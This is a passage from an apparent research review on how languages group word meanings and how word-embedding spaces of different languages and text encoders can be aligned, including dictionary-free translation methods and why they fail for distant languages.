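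*Universal and cultural factors shape body part vocabularies* (2024) found that most colexifications of body parts, in which one word names more than one part, occur in only one or two language families. Even the concepts that Youn and colleagues studied show regional patterns. In *Lexibank 2* (2025), a large collection of word lists, languages from six South American families have one word for both sun and moon.

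### Emotion words

Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, studied 24 emotion concepts using a database of colexifications (cases where one word names more than one concept) in 2,474 languages. For each of 20 language families, they linked the concepts that share a word and divided the resulting network into clusters. They compared the families' clusters using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if two families group the concepts identically and 0 if they agree only as much as chance would predict.

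The average for emotions was .09. Networks with few links can lower the index artificially, so the team repeated the comparison using only clusters that matched better than chance, which raised the average to .22. Colour concepts scored .35 and .41 in the same two comparisons. Colour is a useful control because faults in the database or the method should affect it too. The gap remained when the team used equal numbers of colour and emotion concepts.

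Language families group emotions differently. Anxiety is close to fear in the Tai-Kadai languages, which include Thai, but closer to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic languages, which include Vietnamese. Anger is close to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus, and to *hate*, *bad* and *proud* in the Austronesian languages. Some Austronesian languages have one word for both pity and love.

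Languages mostly keep pleasant and unpleasant emotions apart, but they group the emotions within each side differently. Jackson and colleagues asked 200 people to rate the concepts on six dimensions, then tested how much worse a statistical model predicted the clusters when they removed each dimension. The loss of fit was largest for valence, meaning how pleasant an emotion is (323.5 on average), and activation, meaning how aroused the body is (208.8). It was below 36 for each of the other four. Valence and activation correspond to Osgood's ratings of pleasantness and intensity, but dominance, which resembles his rating of control, had little effect (26.2).

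Majid accepts that emotion words vary but questions some of the details. The evidence for many small languages is mostly word lists, which field linguists often collect through a lingua franca. Linguists also tend to work in one region and share its conventions, so neighbouring languages could look similar because the same people described them. Majid would like researchers to establish word meanings through systematic tests with speakers as well as translation.

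### How closely word neighbourhoods match

A colexification database records that a word can have a certain meaning, but not how often people use it that way. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, studied use directly, comparing the words for 1,010 concepts in 41 languages with word vectors trained on each language's Wikipedia. For each concept and each pair of languages, they found the word's 100 nearest neighbours in one language and measured its cosine similarity to each. They correlated these similarities with those between the translations in the other language, then repeated the process in the other direction. The match is the average of the two correlations. It is relational similarity (RSIM) calculated for one word at a time, using only that word's nearest neighbours.

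| Concept | Average match across languages |
|---|---|
| Best-matched words for numbers, time and close relatives | .49 to .84 |
| *food* | .42 |
| *wind* | .38 |
| *dog* | .37 |
| *sad* | .32 |
| *water* | .28 |
| *move* | .14 |
| *feather*, *branch* | .12 |

A perfect match would score 1, but even two sets of English vectors from different texts score only .53 on average. By that standard, *food* and *dog* match fairly well across languages.

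Of the 21 semantic domains, quantity, time and kinship matched best. The house matched worst, followed by basic actions and technology, then motion. Thompson and colleagues attribute the high scores to the domains' internal structure. In every language that counts in tens, *five* must have nearly the same relation to *ten*, and words for close relatives differ mainly by gender and generation. Exceptions to the usual structure lowered the match. For example, irregular Danish numerals such as *tres* ("sixty"), which comes from "three times twenty", matched other languages less well than other Danish numerals did.

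The kinship result may overstate how similar languages are. Thompson and colleagues took their words from *NorthEuraLex*, a database whose compilers specified which sense they wanted when languages make different distinctions. For example, they asked for "grandfather (e.g. father's father)", so if a language has two words for grandfather, the one for a father's father comes first in the list. Kinship words can therefore match well even if languages classify relatives differently.

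The scores correlate only loosely with human ratings, at .33 for 201 Dutch–English word pairs and .29 for 192 Japanese–English pairs. The Dutch–English correlation rose to .60 when Thompson and colleagues averaged across the words in each domain, so their ranking of domains is more trustworthy than the score of any single word.

Thompson and colleagues found no relationship between how concrete a word is and how well its meaning matches across languages. Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) did find one in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*. They sampled 10,000 words in 35 languages and compared distances between both near and remote words, whereas Thompson and colleagues had used only the 100 words nearest to each word. They sorted the words into ten groups by concreteness, and the more concrete groups matched better (correlation .82).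 Distances within a cluster of related words, such as foods, also matched better than distances between clusters, such as foods and religious words. This difference was modest for vectors trained on Wikipedia, about .04 in the average correlation.

### Differences in meaning and differences in text

Because Thompson and colleagues used trained word vectors, a difference between texts can look like a difference in meaning. In one of their own examples, the nearest neighbours of English *beautiful* include *colourful*, *love* and *delicate*, while those of French *beau* include the words for brother, father and son, probably because French uses *beau* to form in-law terms such as *beau-frère* (brother-in-law). The low match reflects this feature of French vocabulary and is not evidence that French speakers have a different idea of beauty. Differences in the size and topics of the training texts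 can also lower the match.

Thompson and colleagues obtained similar results with vectors trained on film subtitles and on a mixture of Wikipedia and web pages. They also argue that the mismatches cannot be only noise, because languages with similar cultures and shared histories match better. This pattern rules out random errors as the only cause, but differences in topic could still explain it, since people in similar societies tend to write about similar things.

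Lewis and colleagues partly controlled for topic. They trained vectors on 38,500 English essays by speakers of 35 other languages, written for an English test in response to the same 28 prompts. This removed the need to translate words, and the main results were the same. Essays were also more alike when their writers shared a native language, even among writers with high marks. The control for topic was only partial because two people can answer the same prompt with very different examples from their own countries.

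The newest large study, *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* (Fu, Chu and colleagues, 2026), relies partly on people's ratings instead of text. In it, 253 speakers of eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and English, rated 207 basic concepts on 13 dimensions, such as colour, taste, number and emotion. A pattern common to all participants accounted for 65.8% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between languages accounted for only 4.2%. This is good evidence that people have similar concepts of basic things. It doesn't rule out other differences, because everyone used the same 13 scales, and a distinction that mattered only to Hindi speakers would not have shown up.

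Fu and colleagues also compared word vectors from 53 languages. When they described each word by its distances from words for the same 13 dimensions, the average correlation between languages was about .56. It was about .40 when they used distances to the whole word list, and .32 when they used only the 100 nearest neighbours. Coarse descriptions of meaning therefore match better across languages than detailed ones. Thompson and colleagues' scores are low partly because they compared fine distinctions among words that are already close in meaning.

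### Shared history, geography, culture and climate

Most of these studies found that some pairs of languages match better than others for reasons other than chance. In Jackson and colleagues' data, geographically closer language families had more similar emotion clusters, although the correlation with distance was only −.26. Thompson and colleagues measured cultural similarity using 92 traits in areas such as subsistence and marriage. Languages of similar cultures matched better, even after the researchers controlled for language history and geographic distance. Together, the three factors explained 36% of the variation in how well languages matched.

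These findings conflict with Youn and colleagues' result, which may be because the studies used different measures. When Thompson and colleagues scored languages by colexification, the relationship with culture disappeared, and the score explained far less of the variation in the Dutch–English ratings than their own measure did. Dictionaries list rare senses alongside common ones, so two words can have the same entries while people use them quite differently. Lewis and colleagues used word vectors to reanalyse Youn and colleagues' 22 concepts. For 20 of them, languages spoken closer together had more similar patterns.

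It is less clear which factor matters. When Fu and colleagues included climate, it was the strongest predictor for word vectors (a standardised coefficient of .28), followed by language history (.22). The effects of culture (.07) and geography (.05) were not statistically significant. In vectors trained partly on film subtitles, however, culture had a significant effect (.22). Neighbouring peoples often share their climate, ancestry and customs, so these influences are hard to separate. For premise 1, it matters more that similarity varies from one pair of languages to another.

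### Words for harm, insult and duty

Numbers and kinship terms are weak evidence about the vocabulary that matters most for safety. The domains closest to that vocabulary in Thompson and colleagues' ranking are "emotions and values" and "social and political relations", which came seventh and eighth from the bottom of the 21. The ranking has no domain for law, religion or warfare, so it has no separate figure for words about crime, punishment or obligation.

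Languages overlap somewhat in how they express the most general judgements, since Jackson and colleagues found that valence shapes emotion words across language families. But the words for *good* and *bad* also have many other meanings. In Liang and colleagues' dictionaries they averaged 5.62 and 4.64 senses, placing both among the ten most ambiguous of the 60 concepts. Fukuya, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023), in *Central emotions and hubs in a colexification network*, identified the same two concepts, along with *want* and *love*, as the hubs that connect many other emotions. German *böse*, for example, can mean either "evil" or "angry". A word for something bad can therefore have different neighbours in two languages even if their speakers condemn the same acts.

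The most relevant evidence on insults is *The (moral) language of hate* (2023), which compared hateful terms in 25 languages with words for several kinds of moral concern. On average, the hateful terms were most similar to words about purity and least similar to words about care. The statistical model let the overall level of similarity vary by language, but it estimated a single ordering of the moral concerns for all of them. The result is therefore an average pattern and doesn't show how alike the 25 languages are.

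No study of comparable size seems to cover words for honour, consent or duty. *From Text to Thought*, a review of text analysis in psychology, suggests using colexification to compare moral values across cultures. If Lewis and colleagues are right about concreteness, such abstract words should match less well than words for food or body parts, but Thompson and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect this. A missing word would not prove that the concept is missing, because people whose language has no noun for consent can still say that someone agreed freely. Speakers of two languages that both have the noun can also disagree about which acts count as consent.

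## Translating words without a dictionary

Languages group many meanings differently, but the spaces that models learn from them could still have nearly the same shape. This is premise 2 of the argument for transfer, and the strongest early evidence for it came from translation. Between 2013 and 2018, researchers translated words by fitting one language's space onto another's, at first with a small dictionary and later with none. They call this task bilingual lexicon induction.

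### A linear map from a small dictionary

Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, plotted the vectors for the numbers from one to five and for a few animals, in English and in Spanish. After they had rotated the plots by hand, the two languages' words formed similar patterns. They then tested whether a single linear map could carry the whole English space onto the Spanish one. They trained word vectors separately for each language, translated the 5,000 most frequent English words with Google Translate, and looked for the matrix W that minimises

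Σ ‖Wxᵢ − zᵢ‖², summed over the word pairs,

where xᵢ is the vector of an English word and zᵢ that of its translation. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by W and took the Spanish word with the highest cosine similarity to the result.

They tested the map on the next 1,000 words, which had not been used to fit it. It gave the right Spanish word 33% of the time, compared with 13% for a method that picked the most similar spelling. With vectors trained on several billion words of news, accuracy rose to 53%, and the right word was among the five nearest 75% of the time. The figure of almost 90% in the paper's abstract is the top-five score for only about half of the words, those whose mapped vectors landed closest to some Spanish word. However, the scoring was strict, because it counted synonyms as errors. Many of the real errors were also close in meaning. For *imperio* ("empire"),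 the map's top three translations were *dictatorship*, *imperialism* and *tyranny*.

These results support premise 2 because the test words were not used to fit the map. If Spanish words had been arranged differently from English ones, a map fitted to one set of words would have been useless for another. The evidence was weaker for less similar languages. Accuracy was 27% from English to Czech and 10% from English to Vietnamese, although Mikolov and colleagues attribute part of the Vietnamese result to the many synonyms in that model's vocabulary.

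### Why later researchers used a rotation

A linear map can stretch a space as well as rotate it, so its success shows only that two spaces are isomorphic in a loose sense. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation*, argued for a stricter map on practical grounds. The 2013 method fitted W by reducing distances but chose translations by cosine, which ignores length. Xing and colleagues gave every vector a length of 1 and fitted the map by cosine too. The mapped vectors must then also have length 1, and a linear map that preserves every length is a rotation or reflection. The new method's best accuracy from English to Spanish was 41.0%, compared with 35.4% for the older method, though some of the gain may have come from rescaling the vectors.

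Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, reached the same restriction by a different argument. The similarity between an English word and an Italian word should be the same whichever word one maps into the other's space. This requires that if W maps English into Italian, its transpose Wᵀ maps Italian into English. A word mapped into the other language and back should return to where it started, so WᵀW must be the identity matrix, which makes W orthogonal. They compare the two spaces to two maps of England drawn without a compass, identical except that one is rotated by an unknown angle. Experiments are still needed to find out whether an orthogonal map fits real languages.

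Wrong pairs also affect a rotation less, because it has less freedom to adapt to them. Smith and colleagues replaced the dictionary with words spelled identically in English and Italian, such as *DNA* and *tortilla*. Their method still translated 40% of the test words correctly, compared with 43% using a proper dictionary, while the unrestricted linear map fell from 34% to 1%. The rotation's success is better evidence for shared geometry than the 2013 results, since a rotation cannot change distances within a language.

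### How a match without pairs is possible

Identical spellings still act as a kind of dictionary, and they don't help between English and Chinese. The shape of the two languages' spaces can be enough to match them without any known word pairs.

Consider again the four words on a circle, with *dog* at 0 degrees, *cat* at 20, *bread* at 90 and *tax* at 200. Their Spanish translations are the same points turned by 50 degrees. Now suppose that nobody knows which Spanish word means what. The angles from each English word to the other three, sorted from smallest to largest, are:

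| | Angles to the other words |
|---|---|
| *dog* | 20, 90, 160 |
| *cat* | 20, 70, 180 |
| *bread* | 70, 90, 110 |
| *tax* | 110, 160, 180 |

Every list is different, and *perro* is the only Spanish word with the list 20, 90, 160. Because the spacing is irregular, only one rotation lines up the two sets of points. If the four words were at the corners of a square, every list would be 90, 90, 180. Eight rotations and reflections would then fit equally well, and you couldn't tell from the geometry which was right.

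Real languages match only approximately, so the method works only if the irregularities that distinguish words are larger than the differences between the languages. Even a good fit can produce wrong translations. If *pan* and *impuesto* were swapped, as in the earlier table, the method would translate *bread* as *impuesto* ("tax"). High accuracy on a test dictionary, unlike a good fit, shows that words with the same meaning occupy corresponding positions.

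Matching the spaces requires their finer detail as well as their coarse shape. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) tried matching only the average of each cloud of points and how far it spreads in each direction, which is like fitting one ellipsoid onto another. An ellipsoid looks the same after a flip along any of its axes, so in 300 dimensions there are 2³⁰⁰ equally good fits. The attempt failed even with a standard method for choosing among the flips.

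### Adversarial mapping

Conneau and colleagues started with separate word embeddings for each language, trained on that language's Wikipedia using fastText, a successor to word2vec. They represented each word as a vector of 300 numbers and kept the 200,000 most frequent words in each language.

The next step is a game between the map W and a second neural network, the discriminator. The discriminator receives a vector that is either a mapped English word, Wx, or a genuine Spanish word, y, and estimates the probability that it is a mapped one. Its training minimises

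−average of log P(mapped | Wx) − average of log P(genuine | y),

which rewards it for telling the two apart. W's training minimises the same expression with the labels exchanged, which rewards W for fooling the discriminator. The two take turns. If the discriminator can no longer do better than guessing, the mapped English cloud has the same shape and position as the Spanish one. After each step, a small correction keeps W close to a rotation. The discriminator sees only the 50,000 most frequent words, because rare words have less reliable vectors.

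The researchers use the game's rough map to build a synthetic dictionary of frequent words, keeping only pairs in which each word is the other's nearest neighbour. They then compute the Procrustes rotation from these pairs, as they would with a real dictionary. Repeating the cycle added less than one percentage point.

The last step deals with hubs, which are words that turn up as the nearest neighbour of a great many others. Hubs are common in spaces with many dimensions, and a plain nearest-neighbour search returns them far too often. Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) corrects for this by penalising words that are close to everything:

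CSLS(Wx, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y)

Here r(y) is the average cosine between y and its ten nearest neighbours among the mapped English words, and r(Wx) is the same average for Wx among the Spanish words. Suppose, to invent an example, that *kitten* has a cosine of .60 with *gatito*, the correct translation, and .65 with the hub *cosa* ("thing"). If r is .45 for *gatito* and .60 for *cosa*, then *gatito* scores 1.20 − .45 = .75 and *cosa* scores 1.30 − .60 = .70, so *gatito* wins. (The term r(Wx) is the same for both and doesn't affect the choice.)

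Without a dictionary, it is also hard to know when to stop training. The team based this decision on the average cosine similarity between 10,000 frequent words and their predicted translations, which rose and fell with the true accuracy.

The table gives the percentage of 1,500 test words that each method translated correctly into English. The last column is for a Procrustes rotation fitted on a real dictionary of 5,000 words, also with CSLS.

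| Into English from | Adversarial game alone | Full method, no dictionary | With a dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 71.3 | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| French | 61.9 | 82.1 | 82.4 |
| German | 59.6 | 72.2 | 72.4 |
| Russian | 41.5 | 59.1 | 63.7 |
| Chinese | 22.3 | 31.4 | 36.7 |
| Esperanto | 12.1 | 25.6 | 25.3 |

For the three western European languages, the method did about as well without a dictionary as with one. One likely reason is that the synthetic dictionary could contain more than 5,000 pairs. For Russian and Chinese, the method did worse without a dictionary. From English into Chinese, it scored 32.5% without one and 42.7% with one. Scores for Esperanto were low partly because the test dictionary didn't account for words' multiple meanings. The right English word was among the top five candidates 43.9% of the time.

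In the last column, even with 5,000 known pairs, the best rotation translated only about a third of Chinese words correctly. No rotation fitted well, so finding the best one was not the main problem.

The method also worked better with vectors from Wikipedia, translating 66.2% of English test words into Italian, compared with 45.1% for vectors from general web text. Conneau and colleagues attributed most of this difference to the texts and suggested that Wikipedia's language editions have similar patterns of word use. Part of the match between two spaces may therefore come from people writing about the same subjects in the same style.

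### Self-learning from similarity distributions

*A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2018) describes a method that doesn't need the adversarial game. It starts with the trick from the four-word example. The method computes each word's similarity to every other word in the same language, sorts each word's list of similarities, and pairs words across the two languages whose sorted lists are most alike. For instance, the sorted list for English *two* is much like the one for Italian *due* ("two") and unlike the one for *cane* ("dog").

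With real languages, this first dictionary is terrible, with only 0.52% of its English–Italian entries correct. It was still better than chance. After a rotation fitted to it, true translations had an average cosine of .112, compared with .009 for a random rotation and .582 for the best rotation fitted on known pairs. The method then alternates between computing the Procrustes rotation for the current dictionary and using the rotated space to draw up a new one. Each round tends to produce a better dictionary than the last, even from such a poor start, because correct pairs all fit roughly the same rotation, while wrong pairs fit different ones and their effects partly cancel out.

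The simple version of this loop got stuck on bad solutions. Artetxe and colleagues avoided this by ignoring a random 90% of the similarities in the early rounds and a smaller share in later ones. They also matched words in both directions and used CSLS to pick the pairs. Without CSLS, accuracy fell to zero for all four language pairs they tested. Accuracy was also practically zero when they started from a random dictionary instead of the sorted lists.

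They trained their vectors on web pages and news, so matching Wikipedia articles could not explain the results. They ran each method ten times and counted a run as successful if accuracy exceeded 5%:

| From English into | Successful runs, adversarial | Successful runs, self-learning | Average accuracy, self-learning | Best earlier method with a dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 3 | 10 | 48.1% | 45.3% |
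| German | 9 | 10 | 48.2% | 44.1% |
| Spanish | 6 | 10 | 37.3% | 36.6% |
| Finnish | 0 | 10 | 32.6% | 32.9% |

Finnish is unrelated to English, and the adversarial method never got above 2% on it. Self-learning did almost as well on Finnish as the best method with a dictionary, so the adversarial method failed at least partly because of its search. Self-learning also produced near-zero scores in later tests on more languages.

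All these methods provide evidence of shared geometry but not shared coordinates. A rule for English words could work on Spanish words after the mapping, but only because the researchers have rotated one space onto the other.

### From words to sentences

Translating word by word from a list works poorly, because languages differ in word order and most words have several meanings. But a word list was enough to start training systems that learned to translate whole sentences without any translated sentences to learn from.

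Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2017) built one of the first unsupervised translation systems, described in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*. They mapped French and English word vectors into one space with an earlier form of self-learning, which used numerals as its starting dictionary. A single encoder, the part of the system that processes the input sentence, used these vectors for both languages. The system was trained on two tasks. In denoising, it received a sentence with some neighbouring words swapped and had to restore the original, which taught it normal word order. In back-translation, it translated a French sentence into English and then had to recover the original French from its own translation. Because the correct answer was always a real sentence, the system learned to produce good French from bad English, and its improved translations were used in the next round of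 training.

In *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2017), Lample, Conneau and colleagues used the same two tasks but started from the adversarial word dictionary. Their first translation model replaced each word with its dictionary translation. They also trained a discriminator to identify a sentence's language from its encoding, and trained the encoder to prevent this.

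Researchers score such systems with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. In English-to-French experiments by Artetxe's team, word-by-word replacement scored 6.25 and the full system scored about 15. The system by Lample's team also scored about 15, which they say matches a similar system trained on 100,000 translated sentence pairs. Five months later, Lample, Ott and colleagues reached 28.1 in *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2018). *Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018) applied the self-learning map from the same year to short phrases as well as words, fitting it on the 20,000 most frequent words and then using it for everything else.

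These systems show that a rough match between word spaces is enough to bootstrap translation. They are weaker evidence that sentence spaces are alike, because the shared encoder and the discriminator pushed the two languages' representations together during training.

Most current translation systems instead use one model trained on all their languages from the start, so nobody has to fit one finished space onto another. Dedicated systems are usually transformers trained on millions of sentences with human translations, often for many languages at once. Developers add back-translated sentences where human translations are scarce. General-purpose language models learn to translate largely from pretraining on text in many languages, including some translations.

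### Mapping between text encoders

Matching spaces without pairs has since been used for a different purpose. Search systems store documents as embeddings, using a text encoder that turns a whole passage into one vector. Different encoders produce incompatible vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether someone who had stolen a database of vectors, but had neither the texts nor the encoder, could translate the vectors into the space of a known encoder and so recover information about the documents.

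Their method, vec2vec, passes vectors from both encoders through a common space and uses discriminators much as the 2017 word method did. It also requires that a vector translated into the other space and back return unchanged, and that translated vectors keep their similarities to one another. For each encoder they used a million passages from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers, with no passage in both sets. When they translated the vectors of new passages, the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the right one between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair of encoders.

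Some of the perfect scores are weak evidence that the method works, because encoders built on the same base model already had such similar vectors that the right match was nearly always the nearest one without any translation. Encoders with different base models, such as E5 and GTR, are a better test, since their untranslated vectors did no better than chance. The method was unstable on these pairs, and only 3 of 15 training runs between unrelated encoders reached 80% accuracy. On medical records, accuracy for encoders with different base models dropped to between 1% and 60%.

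*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) got better results with a much simpler method. It groups each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters and matches the clusters by their similarities to one another, assuming that these similarities are irregular enough to allow only one good match. It repeats this 30 times, describes each passage by its similarity to the matched clusters, and pairs it with the average of the 50 most similar passages from the other encoder. It then fits a Procrustes rotation and refines the result over several rounds. The table compares the two methods on a few encoder pairs.

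| From → to | Same base model | Untranslated | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE → E5 | yes | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Granite → GTR | no | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| GTR → E5 | no | 0% | 84% | 98% |
| E5 → GTR | no | 0% | 82% | 96% |

Across all 20 pairs, mini-vec2vec scored between 96% and 100%. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needed one to seven days on a graphics processor. The map is linear and close to a rotation, so different encoders evidently arrange the same kind of text in much the same way. The mapped vectors were usually nearer to the right passage than to any other, but the match was not exact. After Dar removed each space's average vector, their average cosine similarity with their targets was only .49 to .71.

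Both studies mapped between encoders that were given English text from a single source, and Jha and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which language the hidden documents are in. The encoders' inputs therefore shared a vocabulary, a range of topics and ways of dividing up meaning, all of which can differ between English and Javanese texts. The results make it less likely that differences between models would prevent two languages' spaces from matching, but they leave open whether differences between the languages would.

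## Why dictionary-free translation fails for distant languages

Translation without a dictionary worked well between English and its closer relatives but failed almost completely between many other languages. Researchers disagree about why. One possibility is that no linear map carries one language's space well onto the other's, which would count against premise 2 of the argument for transfer. Another is that a good map exists but the algorithm can't find it without known word pairs. Researchers can tell these apart by using a dictionary to fit a map between the same vectors, then testing it on words outside that dictionary. If it translates them correctly, the spaces match reasonably well and the algorithm had failed to find the map.

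### From Spanish to Finnish

Søgaard and colleagues found that the word graphs of even closely related languages are rarely isomorphic, meaning that their links rarely match exactly. The English and German graphs were not isomorphic, and only one of ten random samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations gave isomorphic graphs. But a map between two languages can still translate most words correctly when many links differ.

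Their translation experiments are more informative. On six languages that the adversarial method's inventors had not tested, they compared it with a simpler alternative. The adversarial method trains a map to produce word vectors that a second network cannot distinguish from the target language's. The alternative is a Procrustes rotation that starts from words spelled the same in both languages. The table gives the percentage of test words that each method translated correctly, and the eigenvector similarity of the two spaces (higher means less alike).

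| | No word pairs | Identical spellings as pairs | Eigenvector similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.89 | 82.62 | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.83 | 52.63 | 2.56 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.06 | 46.56 | 3.27 |
| English–Turkish | 32.71 | 39.22 | 3.14 |
| English–Finnish | 0.09 | 28.01 | 7.33 |
| English–Greek | 0.07 | 42.96 | 5.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.00 | 31.45 | 6.61 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.62 | 24.35 | 3.98 |

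The adversarial method translated fewer than one in a thousand words from English into Finnish, Greek or Estonian. The Finnish and Estonian vectors were usable, though, since the same method mapped one set onto the other with 29.62% accuracy. When the algorithm started from words spelled identically in both languages, it found maps from English that translated between 28% and 43% of the words, so the adversarial method had failed to find maps that existed. But these maps were much less accurate than the one from English to Spanish, which suggests the search was not the only problem.

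With different random starts, the adversarial method did about as well on Finnish, Estonian and Greek as on Turkish in roughly one run out of ten. This is further evidence that a map exists, because those runs could not have done so well without one. In later experiments by Patra and colleagues, the same method reached 37.9% from English to Greek.

Søgaard and colleagues tested whether the method failed for Finnish because there was too little Finnish text. Their Finnish Wikipedia contained about 12 million words, compared with 363 million for Spanish. When they repeated the experiment with 1.7 billion words of Finnish from the web, accuracy was still 0.0%, so a shortage of text is unlikely to explain the whole failure. The test isn't conclusive, because the new Finnish text came from web pages while the English text apparently still came from Wikipedia, and that kind of mismatch can make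 the method fail even for Spanish.

Søgaard and colleagues suspected that grammar was the cause. Finnish and Estonian are agglutinative, meaning they build words by adding one ending after another, and both have more than ten grammatical cases. A single noun therefore appears in many forms, each with its own vector. But Hungarian is also agglutinative, with as many cases, and it reached 45%, while Greek has three cases and failed. English marks grammatical relations mainly on the dependent word, as when it adds *'s* to the owner in *the man's house*. Søgaard and colleagues proposed that problems arise when English is paired with a language that does not. This fits the six new languages, but they acknowledge that French is an exception.

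Across the eight language pairs in the table, eigenvector similarity correlates at −.89 with accuracy without word pairs and at −.69 with accuracy using identical spellings. Differences in shape may therefore hurt the search for a map more than they hurt the best available map, though eight pairs are too few to be confident. Vectors with fewer dimensions raised accuracy for the languages that had failed, to 15.33% for Finnish, 13.53% for Estonian and 24.17% for Greek, but lowered it to 50.33% for Spanish. Søgaard and colleagues suggest that longer vectors pick up rare peculiarities of each language, which make the shapes harder to match.

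### Different topics and different training methods

The adversarial method can fail even between similar languages if their vectors are trained on different kinds of text. Søgaard and colleagues trained English and Spanish vectors on three kinds of text (parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents), with 1.1 million sentences of each. Accuracy was good when both languages used the same kind of text and close to zero when they didn't. Many of the mismatched combinations gave decent results when words spelled identically in both languages served as a starting dictionary. Finnish and Hungarian did poorly without a dictionary even when the kinds of text matched, perhaps because 1.1 million sentences were too few.

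The way a program learns its vectors matters just as much. fastText can learn them by predicting a word's neighbours from the word (skip-gram) or a word from its neighbours (CBOW). When Søgaard and colleagues used skip-gram for English and CBOW for Spanish, accuracy fell from 81.89% to zero. The CBOW vectors matched human ratings of Spanish word similarity about as well as the skip-gram vectors did, so their quality doesn't explain the drop.

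Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018), in *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, removed the difference between languages by mapping English onto English. They took two separate samples of English Wikipedia, each with more than 400 million words, and trained word vectors on them with five programs. When the same program trained both sets of vectors, the adversarial method matched over 99% of test words to themselves. When the programs differed, it matched none in any of the ten combinations. Yet a Procrustes rotation fitted on 5,000 known pairs matched between 96.7% and 99.9%.

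In those ten cases, a nearly perfect map existed, but the algorithm failed to find it every time. Centring the vectors and rescaling them to the same length made no difference. The second network quickly learned to tell the two sets of vectors apart, and the map never became good enough to make them indistinguishable. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the search gets stuck in local optima, which are maps that no small adjustment can improve even though a much better one exists. A score of zero without a dictionary is therefore very weak evidence that two languages have different concept spaces.

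A search can also find the right group of related words but pick the wrong word from it. Patra and colleagues created an artificial set of points with a few large clusters and smaller ones inside them. The adversarial method found the correct transformation only half the time. In the other runs, it lined up the large clusters but put the small ones in the wrong places. The researchers saw similar errors between English and Russian, where the method translated *aunt* as the word for "grandmother", *comedian* as "actor" and *Uruguay* as "Argentina". Giving the method a few known pairs corrected these mistakes.

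### A few hundred word pairs

The self-learning method searches more reliably, and it had worked even for English and Finnish. *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues, 2019) tested it on 15 languages, translating from each into every other (210 combinations). The vectors came from large collections of web pages and Wikipedia.

Translations were scored by mean reciprocal rank. Each test word earns 1/r if its correct translation is in position r on the list of candidates, and the score is the average over all test words. A method that always ranks the correct word first scores 1, and one that always ranks it second scores .5. Without a dictionary, 87 of the 210 language pairs scored .01 or less, including all 14 from Korean, all 14 from Thai and 10 of the 14 from Basque. When the same procedure started from 500 or 1,000 word pairs, no language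 pair scored that low. The table gives some examples.

| | No word pairs | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian to Basque | .000 | .266 | .300 |
| Korean to Turkish | .000 | .264 | .279 |
| Finnish to Korean | .000 | .192 | .211 |
| Indonesian to Thai | .000 | .188 | .226 |
| Turkish to Thai | .000 | .109 | .137 |

When Vulić and colleagues gave both kinds of method the same self-learning and careful preparation of the vectors, the version with a dictionary did better in all 210 cases, even with a dictionary of only 500 word pairs. Several earlier studies had found that methods without a dictionary did about as well as methods with one. Vulić and colleagues argue that those comparisons were unfair, because the methods with a dictionary often lacked the self-learning and vector preparation that the dictionary-free methods included.

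Even with a dictionary of 5,000 word pairs, scores varied widely between languages. The average score for translating into the other 14 languages was .374 from Hungarian, .251 from Korean and .148 from Thai. The dictionary gave the search a good starting point in all three cases, so most of this difference must come from the vectors, the test dictionaries or the fit between the spaces. Complicated word endings can't be the general explanation, because Hungarian has a great many and scored highest of the three, while Thai has very few and scored lowest.

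Later work improved the search further. *Robust Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Word Embedding using Domain Flow Interpolation* (2022) describes an adversarial method that moves from one space to the other through intermediate steps. The method trained successfully on seven languages distant from English, including Finnish, Arabic and Hindi. In *Word Embedding Transformation for Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Lexicon Induction*, Cao and Zhao (2021) rotated and rescaled the vectors of both languages to make the two spaces more alike in shape before matching them, and got particularly strong results on distant languages.

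Researchers also rarely lack word pairs entirely. *Don't Forget Cheap Training Signals Before Building Unsupervised Bilingual Word Embeddings* (2022) found identical strings even between languages with different scripts. These were mostly digits, punctuation marks, names in Latin letters and untranslated English words, and they were enough to start a good map.

### Unsupervised translation of sentences

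Two studies from 2020 found the same weaknesses in systems that learn to translate whole sentences without translated examples. *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* (Kim, Graça and Ney, 2020) paired English with five languages. Its systems started from one language model pretrained on both languages, rather than from two separately trained word spaces, so the difficulties are not limited to mapping one word space onto another. The table gives the systems' BLEU scores, out of 100.

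| Into English from | No translated sentences | With translated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| German | 23.8 | 39.5 |
| Russian | 12.0 | 29.1 |
| Kazakh | 2.0 | 10.3 |
| Chinese | 1.5 | 26.2 |
| Gujarati | 0.6 | 9.9 |

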